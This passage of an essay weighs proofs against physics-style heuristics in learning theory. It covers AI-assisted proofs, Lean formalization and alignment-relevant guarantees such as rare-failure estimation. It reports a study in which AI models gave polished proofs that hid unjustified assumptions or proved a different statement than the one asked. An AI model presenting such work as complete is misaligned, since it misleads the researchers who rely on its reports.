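in which two random vectors, g and h, replace the matrix. If one adds ‖x‖‖y‖ times an independent Gaussian to the first problem, the two random functions have the same variance everywhere. Their covariances at (x, y) and (x′, y′) differ by

(‖x‖‖x′‖ − x·x′)(‖y‖‖y′‖ − y·y′),

which is never negative. Gordon's theorem turns this into a one-sided bound: the original value is unlikely to be much below the simpler one.

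*The Gaussian min-max theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (2014) examines when this bound is tight. If f is convex in x and concave in y, and x and y range over convex sets, one can exchange the minimum and the maximum. Applying Gordon's inequality to the exchanged problem then gives a bound in the opposite direction. Training with a convex loss fits this form, so the convex version of the theorem gives the exact error of a trained model in the high-dimensional limit.

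Ordinary least squares shows how short the calculation is. Suppose y = Xβ + σz, with n examples, d < n weights, and standard Gaussian entries in X and z. Let e be the error in the fitted weights and a its length. Training minimizes the length of σz − Xe, and the length of any vector v is the maximum of u·v over vectors u of length at most 1, which gives the min-max form. After the replacement, with e pointing in the best direction, the quantity to minimize is

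√n √(σ² + a²) − a√d.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a squared error of a² = σ²d/(n − d), which equals the noise variance when there are twice as many examples as weights. For 2,000 examples and 1,000 weights, the step replaces two million random numbers with 3,000, and the result depends only on the lengths of a few random vectors.

Statisticians already knew this answer, but the method also works where no elementary formula exists. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016) applies it to a wide range of convex losses and penalties, and notes that earlier high-dimensional results for such estimators relied on heuristic arguments and simulations. *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022) applies it to networks with a fixed random first layer. *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications* (2024) cites exact analyses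 of wide-margin classifiers and adversarial training. The 2020 proof of the replica formula for linear classifiers also relied on Gordon's inequality.

### Who supplied the ideas

A skeptic can object that physicists supplied most of these ideas and used them successfully without proofs. Bayati and Montanari report that extensive numerical experiments had confirmed state evolution before they proved it. Survey propagation supports the objection more strongly. Physicists built this algorithm in 2002, without any theorem, by applying the cavity method to clusters of solutions. It solves large random satisfiability problems, though according to Montanari nobody yet understands its advantages and limits precisely.

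The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick algorithm is a less clear-cut case. Montanari conjectured his result in 2016 based on insights from physics, and he writes that the tree of clusters gave "the key intuition", although the proof doesn't formally use it. People also don't need the theorem to trust a particular output, because the energy of an arrangement is easy to compute. But physicists had known about the tree since the 1980s and had not built such an algorithm. They mostly studied the properties of typical arrangements, not how to find one.

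State evolution also helped because it predicts AMP's behavior for any choice of f, including functions of all the earlier vectors. Montanari could therefore search for the best update rule by solving a control problem for a single random variable. A physicist might have derived the same general rule heuristically, so it is hard to say how much credit belongs to the proof and how much to stating the result so generally.

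State evolution and the convex min-max theorem produce the answer themselves, as the least-squares calculation did, so someone with a new problem can use them to get an exact error without starting from a replica calculation. Feng and colleagues omit replicas from their tutorial for this reason, calling them a useful heuristic that readers do not need in order to understand AMP's exact results. Adaptive interpolation has the replica solution built into its path, so a skeptic can correctly say that its proofs only worked because physicists had already provided the answer.

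## What a proof costs, and how AI is changing the cost

Talagrand spent about eight years on the Parisi formula, and his proof confirmed a value that physicists had used since 1979. People who value the tools that came out of such proofs can still ask what else the same effort could have produced.

Suppose a physicist is 95% sure of a formula, and proving it would take three years, enough time to derive six more equally reliable formulas. The proof would remove a 5% chance of error from one result, while the six derivations would add, on average, 5.7 correct formulas and 0.3 wrong ones. If a correct formula brings one unit of benefit and a wrong one does h units of harm, the proof is the better choice only when 0.05h exceeds 5.7 − 0.3h, which requires h to be above about 16. Most wrong formulas probably do less harm than that, but one that other researchers build on for years, like the 2016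 formula for matrix factorization, might do more.

This argument depends on people being able to spend years on predictions instead of proofs. A doctoral student choosing a topic can do that, but Talagrand was a mathematician and would probably not have spent those eight years on replica calculations. The argument also leaves out by-products such as state evolution. The three years still matter most, and AI is reducing them.

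### Three proofs that used AI

Several papers from 2026 disclose what AI contributed, including the proof of the binary perceptron's capacity. Three others show different kinds of help.

The first concerns Glauber dynamics, a standard way to draw a typical arrangement of spins. It repeatedly picks a spin at random and redraws it with probabilities set by the other spins. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model without an external field, researchers expect this to be very slow at low temperature. Bandeira, El Alaoui and Rödder (2026), in *Mixing of Glauber Dynamics on High Overlap Gibbs Measures*, proved in July that at any temperature, a strong enough field lets the procedure finish in polynomial time, and that the required strength does not depend on the number of spins. Earlier proofs worked for every field, but only up to an inverse temperature of β = 0.295.

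The proof has to show that spins stay weakly correlated even when any subset of them is fixed at any values. Spins fixed against the field could in principle flip many others, but ChatGPT Pro 5.5 found that they flip only a few, so the proof can consider the worst case. It also suggested comparing two independent draws, which agree on nearly all spins when the field is strong. Where the draws disagree, one spin points up and the other down, so the field's effects cancel. This leaves a small system with doubled couplings and no field. Small systems are easy to control. At β = 2, the full coupling matrix can stretch a vector to about four times its length, but the part for a typical group containing 1/1,600 of the spins shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length or less.

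Bandeira and colleagues call these the two key ingredients of their argument. El Alaoui had known the conjecture since 2022. A colleague traced the comparison of two draws to a 1975 paper by J. K. Percus, so part of the model's contribution was to apply an old trick to a problem that specialists had left open. The proof does not reach the de Almeida-Thouless line, and it is still unknown whether Glauber dynamics is fast all the way to that line.

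*Polynomial-time classical algorithms for mean-field models up to the glass transition* (Schmidhuber and Zlokapa, October 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates averages such as the correlation between two spins. Its main example is the Sachdev-Ye-Kitaev model, in which quantum particles interact in random groups of four. Physicists derived equations for the model's large-system behaviour in 1993, but a proof of them appeared only in 2026. The algorithm uses an expansion around the solution of these equations. Brian Swingle had recently proposed a similar expansion and tested it numerically. Schmidhuber and Zlokapa added the missing proof that typical systems stay close enough to that solution, using a rigorous quantum version of the cavity method.

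Forty instances of GPT-6 Astra Pro worked together for several days and found the core idea of the proof. Schmidhuber and Zlokapa then verified, rewrote and simplified the arguments, which fill more than 160 pages. The paper also covers the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model without a field, where the algorithm sums contributions from loops of spins. All loops of length m together contribute a mean square of about β^(2m)/(2m). The sum over all lengths is finite only for β below 1. The algorithm works up to β = 1, where replica symmetry breaks.

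The third paper, *The Replica Symmetric Solution for Hypergraph Independent Sets in the Critical Regime* (Jenssen, Perkins and colleagues, 2026), proves a formula for the probability that a random structure avoids some pattern. For example, a network of 10,000 nodes in which each pair is linked with probability 1% has about 167,000 triangles on average. If triangles occurred independently, the logarithm of the probability of having none would be about −167,000. The formula gives about −81,000, because networks with fewer links are more likely to have no triangles. Most of the probability comes from networks with about 65% of the usual number of links. Having that few links contributes −34,000 to the logarithm, and avoiding the triangles that would still be expected contributes −46,000.

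Jenssen and colleagues had a technical proof of the lower bound that seemed correct, and then discovered a simpler one. While writing out the details, they found a mistake in their argument. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a fix, and GPT-6 Astra helped them trace the idea behind it to a 2008 paper by Chatterjee. All the other proofs are their own. Matthew Kwan and Huy Tuan Pham independently proved nearly the same theorem with more combinatorial methods, which is good evidence that the result is right.

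These cases do not show how often AI succeeds, because researchers rarely publish attempts in which a model failed to find a proof. The researchers in all three cases were also specialists who could recognize a useful idea and check it.

### Proofs with an assumption in the hardest place

A more systematic test had worse results. In *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave eight research problems in statistics to GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models could usually carry out a proof strategy they were given, but could not reliably choose one.

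One pair of problems concerned an estimator of how much of a trait is heritable. GPT-5.4 found the correct formula for the variance of a simplified version, by a different route from the published one. The harder task was to prove that the full estimator is approximately Gaussian in large samples. All three models failed, even after Sun and colleagues named two papers with suitable techniques. Gemini gave a sketch with extra assumptions, GPT-5.4 assumed a variance that it should have derived, and Claude proved a statement about a different central value from the one in the question. The answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude looked polished but avoided the hardest steps.

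Other answers were valid but not useful. In a problem about transferring a prediction model from one site to another, GPT-5.4's error bound contained unspecified quantities, so it did not show how the error depends on the sample size. The model did much better after Sun and colleagues named two relevant papers. In a problem about privacy, it ignored the symmetry of the added noise and answered a more general question, which has a different conclusion. One sentence pointing out the symmetry corrected it.

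The models in this test are older than GPT-6 Astra, and Schmidhuber and Zlokapa's experience suggests that newer ones are better at finding strategies. But an unjustified assumption is a problem in a proof from any source. Replica calculations also contain unjustified steps, but physicists usually say so. When a polished AI proof has a hidden assumption, readers may mistake a heuristic derivation for a theorem. Jaffe and Quinn objected to this kind of confusion in 1993, and AI can now produce such proofs much faster than people can read them.

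### What Lean can check

Formal proof checking removes much of this danger. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An author can leave a gap only by inserting the visible placeholder "sorry" or by adding an assumption that anyone can list. If GPT-5.4 had written its proof in Lean, the assumed variance would have appeared among the theorem's hypotheses.

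The largest such project so far concerns finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite systems of symmetries. The original proof that mathematicians have listed them all fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 authors. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines.

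Most of the errors that this work exposed in the published arguments were minor. The best-known exception is in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026), a 1986 proof by Walter relied on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). The theorem itself is true (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026), and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues reached it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Huxiu credits that route to a new theorem that Axiom proved with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on Solomon's work from 1976.

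A serious error can therefore remain in a published proof for forty years. This weakens the claim that a proof always settles a question. It also supports the physicists' side, since the result held even though the argument for it did not. But it is a reason to prefer machine-checked proofs to ordinary ones, now that they are easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes another large proof, which took about eleven days and uses no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms.

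The list of axioms matters because the software can have flaws. The security company Trail of Bits showed this with a bogus proof of the same theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Listing the proof's axioms reveals a fourth, which requires the user to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Trail of Bits recommends also checking important proofs with independently written kernels.

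No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's main library, for example, defines the logarithm of 0 as 0 so that every number has a logarithm. Let Z be the fraction of weight vectors with which a binary perceptron with N weights stores a set of random patterns. Above capacity, Z is usually 0, so (1/N) log Z should be minus infinity. But in Lean one can prove that (1/N) log Z is never below −log 2. If Z is positive, at least one of the 2^N weight vectors works, so Z is at least 2^−N and the bound holds. If Z is 0, the convention makes the expression 0, which is also above the bound. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but a reader who did not know the convention would conclude that a solution always exists.

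Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, warns that AI-written definitions and statements are more likely than human ones to depart from their intended meaning. People tend to notice such errors quickly, whereas AI agents know less about the context. Someone who understands the subject therefore still has to read the final statement and every definition it uses, though not the proof.

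Nor can Lean check whether a model describes reality, for example whether photographs behave like the Gaussian inputs in a verified formula.

### Spin glasses and learning theory in Lean

Some results about spin glasses have already been formally checked. In August, Kusuoka and Nakajima (2026) strengthened Lopatto's theorem about the de Almeida-Thouless line in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, and checked their main results in Lean. They showed that, strictly inside the region where the symmetric formula is right in the limit, its error for N spins is at most C/N for some constant C. They also proved that the overlap between two random arrangements fluctuates by about 1/√N, with an approximately Gaussian distribution. Their proof does not use the Parisi formula, so it is an independent check on Lopatto's result. But they do not give a value for C,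 so we can't calculate from the theorem how accurate the formula is for 1,000 spins.

They also made the formal statement easier to compare with the printed one. One file lists the main theorems in notation close to the paper's, and a separate theorem proves that the energy function in that file agrees with the more abstract one used in the formal proof.

A Lean proof can also establish a conditional theorem. *Guerra Interpolation and Optimal Transport* (2026) contains 519 formally proved theorems and lemmas in 7,891 lines, but takes Guerra's interpolation and the Parisi formula as explicit hypotheses. A separate project, SpinGlass, is formalizing Talagrand's treatise and already covers Guerra's interpolation and the replica-symmetric bound. Such work can remove hypotheses one at a time, and anyone can see which remain.

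Zhang, Lee and Liu's *AI4SLT* (2026) uses Lean to formalize standard tools from learning theory for bounding how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on training data. They planned the proofs, and Claude Code wrote most of the details. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced about 30,000 lines. It exposed assumptions that textbooks leave out, often about whether certain averages exist. For example, the Lean version of one inequality for Gaussian variables requires f² log f² to have a finite average, but their statement of the inequality in words omits this condition. Such missing assumptions rarely affect the conclusion in practice.

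None of these projects covers a replica formula for learning, such as the one for the optimal error of the perceptron. Zhang and colleagues' tools give upper bounds on the error, whereas replica formulas give its exact value in large systems. Formalizing these formulas would also require other tools, such as adaptive interpolation or state evolution.

### If proofs and guesses both get cheaper

Suppose AI reduces the three-year proof to three weeks. In that time the physicist could have done only about a ninth of the work of deriving a new formula. By the same calculation as before, the proof is worthwhile once a wrong formula does about twice as much harm as a correct one does good, instead of 16 times as much. Many formulas that other people use would meet that standard, so "it is probably right" becomes a much weaker reason to stop at a heuristic derivation.

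But the models that write proofs can also do replica algebra and write simulation code. If they speed up deriving formulas as much as proofs, the physicist again gives up six formulas for each proof, and the threshold returns to 16. Researchers might then produce many more unproved formulas, and the unproved share could grow even as the number of theorems increases.

Proofs are easier for someone else to check than replica calculations. Lean can verify a proof from an unreliable source, provided that a person has checked the statement being proved. No such program exists for replica calculations, and informal checks such as simulations can miss errors. This is a strong reason to ask for a proof of an AI-generated result whenever one is practical.

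Understanding is harder to speed up. Guerra's interpolation was useful beyond its own theorem because people could see that the error term was a square and ask what happens in models where it is not. A formal proof may contain equally useful information, but somebody has to find it. At 50 lines a page, Axiom's proof would fill about 860,000 pages, more than fifty times the length of the original proof.

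Researchers can still extract the ideas with effort. Bandeira and colleagues wrote their paper themselves and explained the two ingredients well enough to reuse them on another problem, recovering hidden signs from noisy comparisons. Sun and colleagues expect human expertise to move towards choosing what to prove and judging the results, and think this may demand more skill than before. People did not always read proofs carefully even when humans wrote all of them. Walter's argument, which any group theorist could have read, was in print for forty years before Axiom's project exposed the false claim.

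## How far deep learning theory can rest on heuristics

Making proofs easier to produce helps only when there is a precise statement to prove. Few such statements exist for today's large neural networks, and most theorists work with approximations that they check by experiment.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this way of working is already producing a theory. The paper calls it learning mechanics because it describes how a network's weights move during training, much as ordinary mechanics describes how bodies move. The aim is to predict coarse quantities, such as the error on new data, accurately in typical cases, and rigorous worst-case bounds matter less. A worst-case bound has to cover every possible data set, including those with random labels, from which no method can learn, so even a true bound may be of little use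 for predicting a network's error on photographs.

Deep learning theorists rely on measurement for much of what proof would otherwise establish. They know the exact update rule for a network's weights and can record every weight at every step, so experiments are easy to run and repeat. Simon and colleagues want a clear experimental test of every major result. They accept unproved assumptions only as temporary tools, which researchers should eventually derive from first principles.

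### Training at the edge of stability

One of their examples concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the network's current weights. Gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the slope of the loss from each weight. On the parabola λx²/2, every step therefore multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If the curvature λ is below 2/η, x approaches the minimum at 0, and if λ is above 2/η, x swings across it ever more widely. For η = 0.02, the threshold is 100.

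In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on small photographs and found that the sharpness climbed to about 2/η and then stayed there. The parabola correctly predicts the threshold of 2/η, but it also implies that training should diverge there. Later work traced the difference to the third derivative of the loss, which makes the oscillations push the network towards flatter regions. In 2025 Cohen and others modelled the whole path of training as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, and their predictions closely match experiments. Nobody has proved that this model holds for realistic networks, and there is still no quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises.

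### Learning rates that transfer across widths

The most practically useful example is the choice of learning rate. Finding a good one takes many training runs, which is too expensive for the largest models. Engineers would like to find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but with the usual settings the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

Suppose a neuron adds up N inputs h₁, …, h_N of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight. One training step with learning rate η changes weight i by ηghᵢ, where g is the error signal, so the neuron's output changes by ηg Σhᵢ², or about ηgN. A learning rate that is right for 128 inputs is therefore 64 times too large for 8,192, and η must shrink like 1/N to keep the change in output the same size.

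Greg Yang and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to whole networks. They write each learning rate as η₀ × width^c and ask which exponents c and initial weight sizes keep training from exploding or stalling as the width goes to infinity. Every acceptable choice leads to a limit in which the network's internal features either stay frozen during training or keep changing. The choice that lets them change, called the maximal update parameterization, is the useful one because most tasks require the network to learn features. In a test on transformers, the type of network behind language models, the best η₀ stayed nearly constant across widths.

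Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of hyperparameter transfer "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness". The theory describes the limit of infinite width, but not how quickly the best learning rate approaches its limit as width grows. If the distance from the limit shrank like 1/log N, where N is the width, the same theory would hold, but halving the distance found at width 256 would require a width of 65,536. Transfer would then be much less useful. Several groups have found that a few eigenvalue statistics converge quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best hyperparameters, which partly explains why transfer works.

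The order of limits is a problem here, as it was in the replica method. The standard calculation lets the width go to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed, but a real network's width is far smaller than the size of its data set. Simon and colleagues think a full theory of transfer will probably have to let width and data grow together.

All such calculations rest on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that most practical networks are finite approximations to an infinite one, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say that it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that no other method can provide.

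### A network whose width grows with its input

Physicists have recently produced more detailed predictions for networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, which Jean Barbier and four co-authors published in May 2025, studies a teacher network with d Gaussian inputs and k hidden neurons. The teacher's output is the sum of the hidden neurons' outputs, weighted by coefficients called readouts, plus noise. A student with the same architecture learns from n examples in the Bayes-optimal setting. As d grows, k grows in proportion to d and n in proportion to d², so the number of examples stays comparable to the number of weights.

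The calculation gives the best achievable error as a function of n/d² and predicts two phases. With few examples, the student learns at most a quadratic approximation to the teacher's rule and cannot identify any individual neuron. Beyond a critical number of examples, its neurons line up with the teacher's, starting with those that have the largest readouts, and the error drops.

Besides the usual replica steps, the derivation needs three assumptions. The first, related to Gaussian equivalence, is that the outputs of the teacher and the replicas on a new input are jointly Gaussian. The second is that each student neuron aligns with at most one teacher neuron, and that the small overlaps between all other pairs matter only through their squares. At d = 150, unrelated neurons have overlaps of about 1/√d, or 0.08. With k = 75 and equal readouts, the squares of these overlaps, summed over all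 pairs and divided by k, come to k/d = 0.5, which is too large to ignore, while the fourth powers come to only 3k/d² = 0.01. The derivation must therefore treat the squares separately, as a large random matrix, and the third assumption replaces that matrix's true distribution with a simpler one that has the same second moment. This replacement keeps correlations that the 2016 formula for matrix factorization left out.

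Barbier and his co-authors checked the predicted error by Monte Carlo sampling at d = 150 and k = 75, a network with 11,250 hidden weights. The agreement was excellent when the sampler started from the teacher's own weights. From a random start and with equal readouts, the sampler also reached the predicted curve for tanh neurons, but it got stuck at the error of the first phase for ReLU neurons.

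Starting the sampler from the answer can still test the calculation, because the sampler can drift away. In one run with d = 200 and n = d², it lost its alignment with the teacher, as the calculation predicts for that amount of data. The check is weaker close to the transition, where a sampler can stay for a long time in a state that is no longer the most probable.

Despite the good match, they do not expect their formulas to be exact. One reason for doubt is the case where each neuron squares its input and the hidden weights are Gaussian. With equal readouts, for example, rotating the hidden weights leaves every output unchanged, so no student can identify individual neurons. A rigorous result covers this case, but the new equations instead seem to predict partial alignment when k is less than about d. The two solutions give incompatible accounts of what the student has learned, yet the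 choice between them depends on a free-energy difference of at most about 1%, and numerical error could explain the discrepancy.

In October 2025 the same group extended the theory to deeper networks in *Statistical physics of deep learning*. They tested the Gaussian assumption directly on a network with 300 inputs and 270,000 training examples, and found that the outputs were Gaussian to within the accuracy of the test. They also sorted their formulas by how much they trust them. For one hidden layer, they conjecture that the theory is exact if the activation function has no quadratic part, as with tanh, and they give a partial proof. If it has one, as with ReLU, they don't know whether the theory is exact.

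The October paper also revises the group's 2024 picture of matrix denoising. That picture matched simulations well, but the group now thinks that correlations it left out in the low-noise phase matter there too.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, apply the cavity method to readouts that fall off as a power law, with the i-th readout proportional to i^(−β) and β above 1/2. The student can recover the i-th neuron only if

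(n/d) vᵢ² / (Δ + error)

exceeds a fixed threshold, where vᵢ is the readout and Δ the noise variance. The number of learnable neurons, k_c, therefore grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and the error is proportional to k_c d/n. For β = 1, four times as many examples double the number of learnable neurons and halve the error. Once all k neurons are learnable, the error falls faster, in proportion to 1/n.

The derivation assumes that overlaps between different neurons are small and that each student neuron's overlap with its own teacher neuron settles at a fixed value. Nguyen and Barbier prove the first assumption when all readouts are equal, and the second remains unproved. Their simulations agree with the predictions, but the sampler starts with the first k_c neurons set to the teacher's values, and k_c comes from the theory being tested. The simulations are therefore a good test of whether the student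 can keep those neurons aligned with the teacher's, and a weaker test of whether it could have learned more.

They also trained ordinary students with Adam, a standard training algorithm. When data were limited, a student with fewer neurons than the teacher made smaller errors than one of full width, because the extra neurons fitted noise. This finite-size benefit does not refute the Discretization Hypothesis, because another method, Bayes-optimal learning, does at least as well with a full-width student.

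### A well-behaved average loss with bad minima on finite data

Theorists have a standard explanation for why simple algorithms succeed on complicated loss functions. They first show that the only minima of the expected loss, which averages over all possible data, are correct solutions and that every other flat point has a downhill direction. They then argue that the loss on a large data set is close to the expected loss and shares these properties.

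For smooth losses, theorems support the second step. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, proved that it can fail when the loss has kinks. They illustrate the mechanism with a function of one variable,

H(t) = −t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The expected value of H is −t², which has a peak at zero. But c is positive half the time, and then c|t| exceeds t² close to zero, so the peak turns into a pit. With n = 10,000, c is typically about 0.01, and the pit reaches 0.005 to each side and is 0.000025 deep. More data makes the pit smaller but no less likely. A small smooth term such as ct² could not do this, because the curvature at zero would stay negative.

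Their theorem concerns phase retrieval, the recovery of a vector w of length 1 from measurements that lose the sign of each aᵢ·w. The loss is the average of

|(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·w)²|.

The expected loss has minima only at w and −w. It is also flat at zero and on a sphere of radius 0.44 in the subspace perpendicular to w, but it decreases in some direction from each of these points. With finite data, false minima appear near the sphere, at points where d of the n terms are zero at once and their kinks meet.

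For every fixed dimension d of at least 4, the probability that a false minimum exists stays above 0.136 as n goes to infinity. The expected number of false minima grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1), which is n for d = 4 and n⁴ for d = 10. Rare data sets can inflate an expected number, as in the binary perceptron, so Wang and colleagues also bounded the second moment.

The theorem assumes noiseless Gaussian measurements. It also keeps d fixed, so it does not cover the high-dimensional limit in which n and d grow together. Algorithms can still find w. In experiments with d = 100, a noisy version of gradient descent that started near the sphere usually found w once there were more than about four measurements per dimension. Others had already proved that rounding off the kinks by a small fixed amount gives a loss with no false minima.

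Nobody doubted that the algorithm works, but the usual explanation of why it works was wrong. Jiang had established the good shape of the expected loss in 2021, and became suspicious of the second step only after failing to prove it. Numerical tests in August 2026 convinced the team that false minima exist, before they had a proof. In small cases with d = 4 and between 12 and 64 measurements, more than half of the random data sets had a false minimum.

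### When an experiment can replace a proof

An experiment can replace a proof when researchers can measure the predicted quantity under the conditions that matter to them. Someone who wants to know whether a learning rate works at width 1,024 can train a network of that width, and would learn less from a theorem about infinite width. The same is true for someone who wants to know the sharpness during training or the error of a particular student model.

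A claim about the best possible error is harder to test, because it covers every learner. But a general theorem guarantees that averaging over the posterior is optimal, so an experimenter only has to sample from the posterior correctly. The experiments on wide networks are convincing where the sampler gets the same result from different starting points, as it did for tanh neurons with equal readouts. They are less convincing where the sampler has to start from the correct solution.

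Experiments cannot show that something is impossible for every algorithm. For some teachers, every algorithm that Barbier and his co-authors tried either missed the aligned solution or took time that grew exponentially with d. They ask whether a particular message-passing algorithm, which never aligns with individual neurons, is the best any polynomial-time method can do for these teachers. Running more algorithms might turn up a better one but could not rule one out. Phase retrieval, for example, looked harder than it was until someone tried a lattice method.

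Claims about limits have a similar problem. The small experiments on false minima found roughly the same probability at 12 measurements as at 64. Those results would also fit a probability that falls very slowly to zero, a possibility that the theorem rules out.

For extrapolation, where people are most tempted to rely on a measured trend, a heuristic derivation is better than a fitted curve because it predicts where the trend should change, so experimenters know where to test it. In the model of Nguyen and Barbier with β = 1, 100 neurons and 200 inputs, the error should fall like 1/√n up to roughly two million examples, ignoring constant factors, and like 1/n after that. Someone who had measured only the first part would expect a hundredfold increase in data beyond that point to cut the error by a factor of 10, whereas the theory predicts a factor of 100.

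Learning-rate transfer also involves extrapolation where it is most useful. Engineers rely on it for the largest models because trying several learning rates on them is too expensive. If the transferred value were somewhat wrong, the model would train a little worse and nobody would know. Tests at a series of smaller widths make such an error less likely, but a proved rate of convergence would be more useful here than another proof that the limit exists.

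### Objections from practitioners and from mathematicians

Many people who build AI systems doubt that deep learning theory matters to their work. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that the systems it can describe are primitive compared with large language models. They expect useful "local theories" of separate parts of a system to emerge long before a theory of the whole.

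Critics reply that the programme has produced few practical results so far. They argue that, apart from the rules for scaling learning rates, it has mostly explained facts engineers already knew, and that engineers could have found those rules by trial and error or from a much simpler model. The one-neuron calculation above partly supports this argument. Other critics think theorists are studying the wrong thing, because what a language model learns depends mainly on structure in its data, which theories of training leave out. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and list it among their open problems. Nobody can yet predict the exponents of real scaling laws from the data and the architecture.

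*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that applies simple physics-style reasoning to the fine-tuning of language models, is a partial counterexample. It examines how a training step on one example changes the model's answer to another. Some fine-tuning methods lower the probability of bad answers, which can also make answers that weren't penalized less likely. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and one training step penalizes the third. The step raises the score of each other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer gains most. With a step of size 1, the probabilities become 71%, 26% and 3%, so the second answer also becomes less likely. Ren uses this "squeezing effect" to explain unexpected behaviour in a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

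The three-answer calculation is exact. It applies to a real network over many steps only if the network's measure of similarity between examples changes slowly, which Ren supports with measurements on handwritten digits. Anyone who can record a model's probabilities during fine-tuning can check the resulting predictions, so the lack of a proof matters little.

People who want theorems first also object that even specialists can miss errors in heuristic arguments. In both matrix factorization and phase retrieval, which are far simpler than a language model, specialists trusted an argument with a false step. A theory of language models will need many more steps, and errors in them will be harder to see. Simon and colleagues, however, tell newcomers that a simple idea that helps with a whole type of problem is usually worth more than a difficult theorem. Classical learning theory put theorems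 first, and its guarantees remain true, but they do not explain why large networks perform so well.

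## What alignment-relevant theory needs from proofs

Statistical physics describes typical behaviour in a large-size limit, while safety claims often concern rare inputs, inputs chosen by an adversary, or situations absent from training. Explaining why large networks perform well therefore does not show that any one of them is safe. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about the extent to which safety claims need proofs.

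### Average error and rare failures

Suppose a theorem gives a model's average error as 5% in the high-dimensional limit, and the formula is accurate to within one percentage point at the model's actual size. If catastrophic errors occur on one input in a thousand instead of one in a million, and the other errors stay the same, the average rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. The formula is compatible with both rates, but a billion uses would produce a million catastrophes at the higher rate and a thousand at the lower. A more rigorous proof of the limit would not help, because catastrophic errors count the same as any others in the average.

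Precision is a problem even when every error counts as a failure. For the student perceptron, an error rate of one in a thousand requires an overlap with the teacher of q = 0.999995, and one in a million requires q = 0.999999999995. Telling these apart requires knowing q to within about five millionths, and a theorem about the limit usually does not establish how large a network must be for the result to be that accurate. The worst-case bounds of classical learning theory do not solve this problem, because they also bound an average over inputs.

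Small failure probabilities are also hard to establish by testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing a test driver, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is slightly generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. The paper also warns that the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same, since other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

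When the true failure rate is far below 1/n, n tests will almost always find no failures. Testing then cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out. Wu and Hilton care about such small probabilities because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. Someone who submits a million random prompts has a 63% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million failure, and someone who searches deliberately may need far fewer.

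### Proofs relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They propose that such a system come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

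One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Formal proof checking could handle most of the verification here. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read, and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier may still run tests, but it must have a proved bound on how much it leaves unchecked.

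Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately, in which case a proof about the model might not hold in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. Every safety strategy also relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

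The reply about explicit assumptions is good, and theorems have the same advantage over replica calculations. The reply about uncertainty is weaker because no proof gives the value of ε. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a thousand guarantees success only 37% of the time, and a guarantee of 99.9% needs an ε of about one in a million. Someone has to estimate ε from observations, which brings back the problem of measuring rare events.

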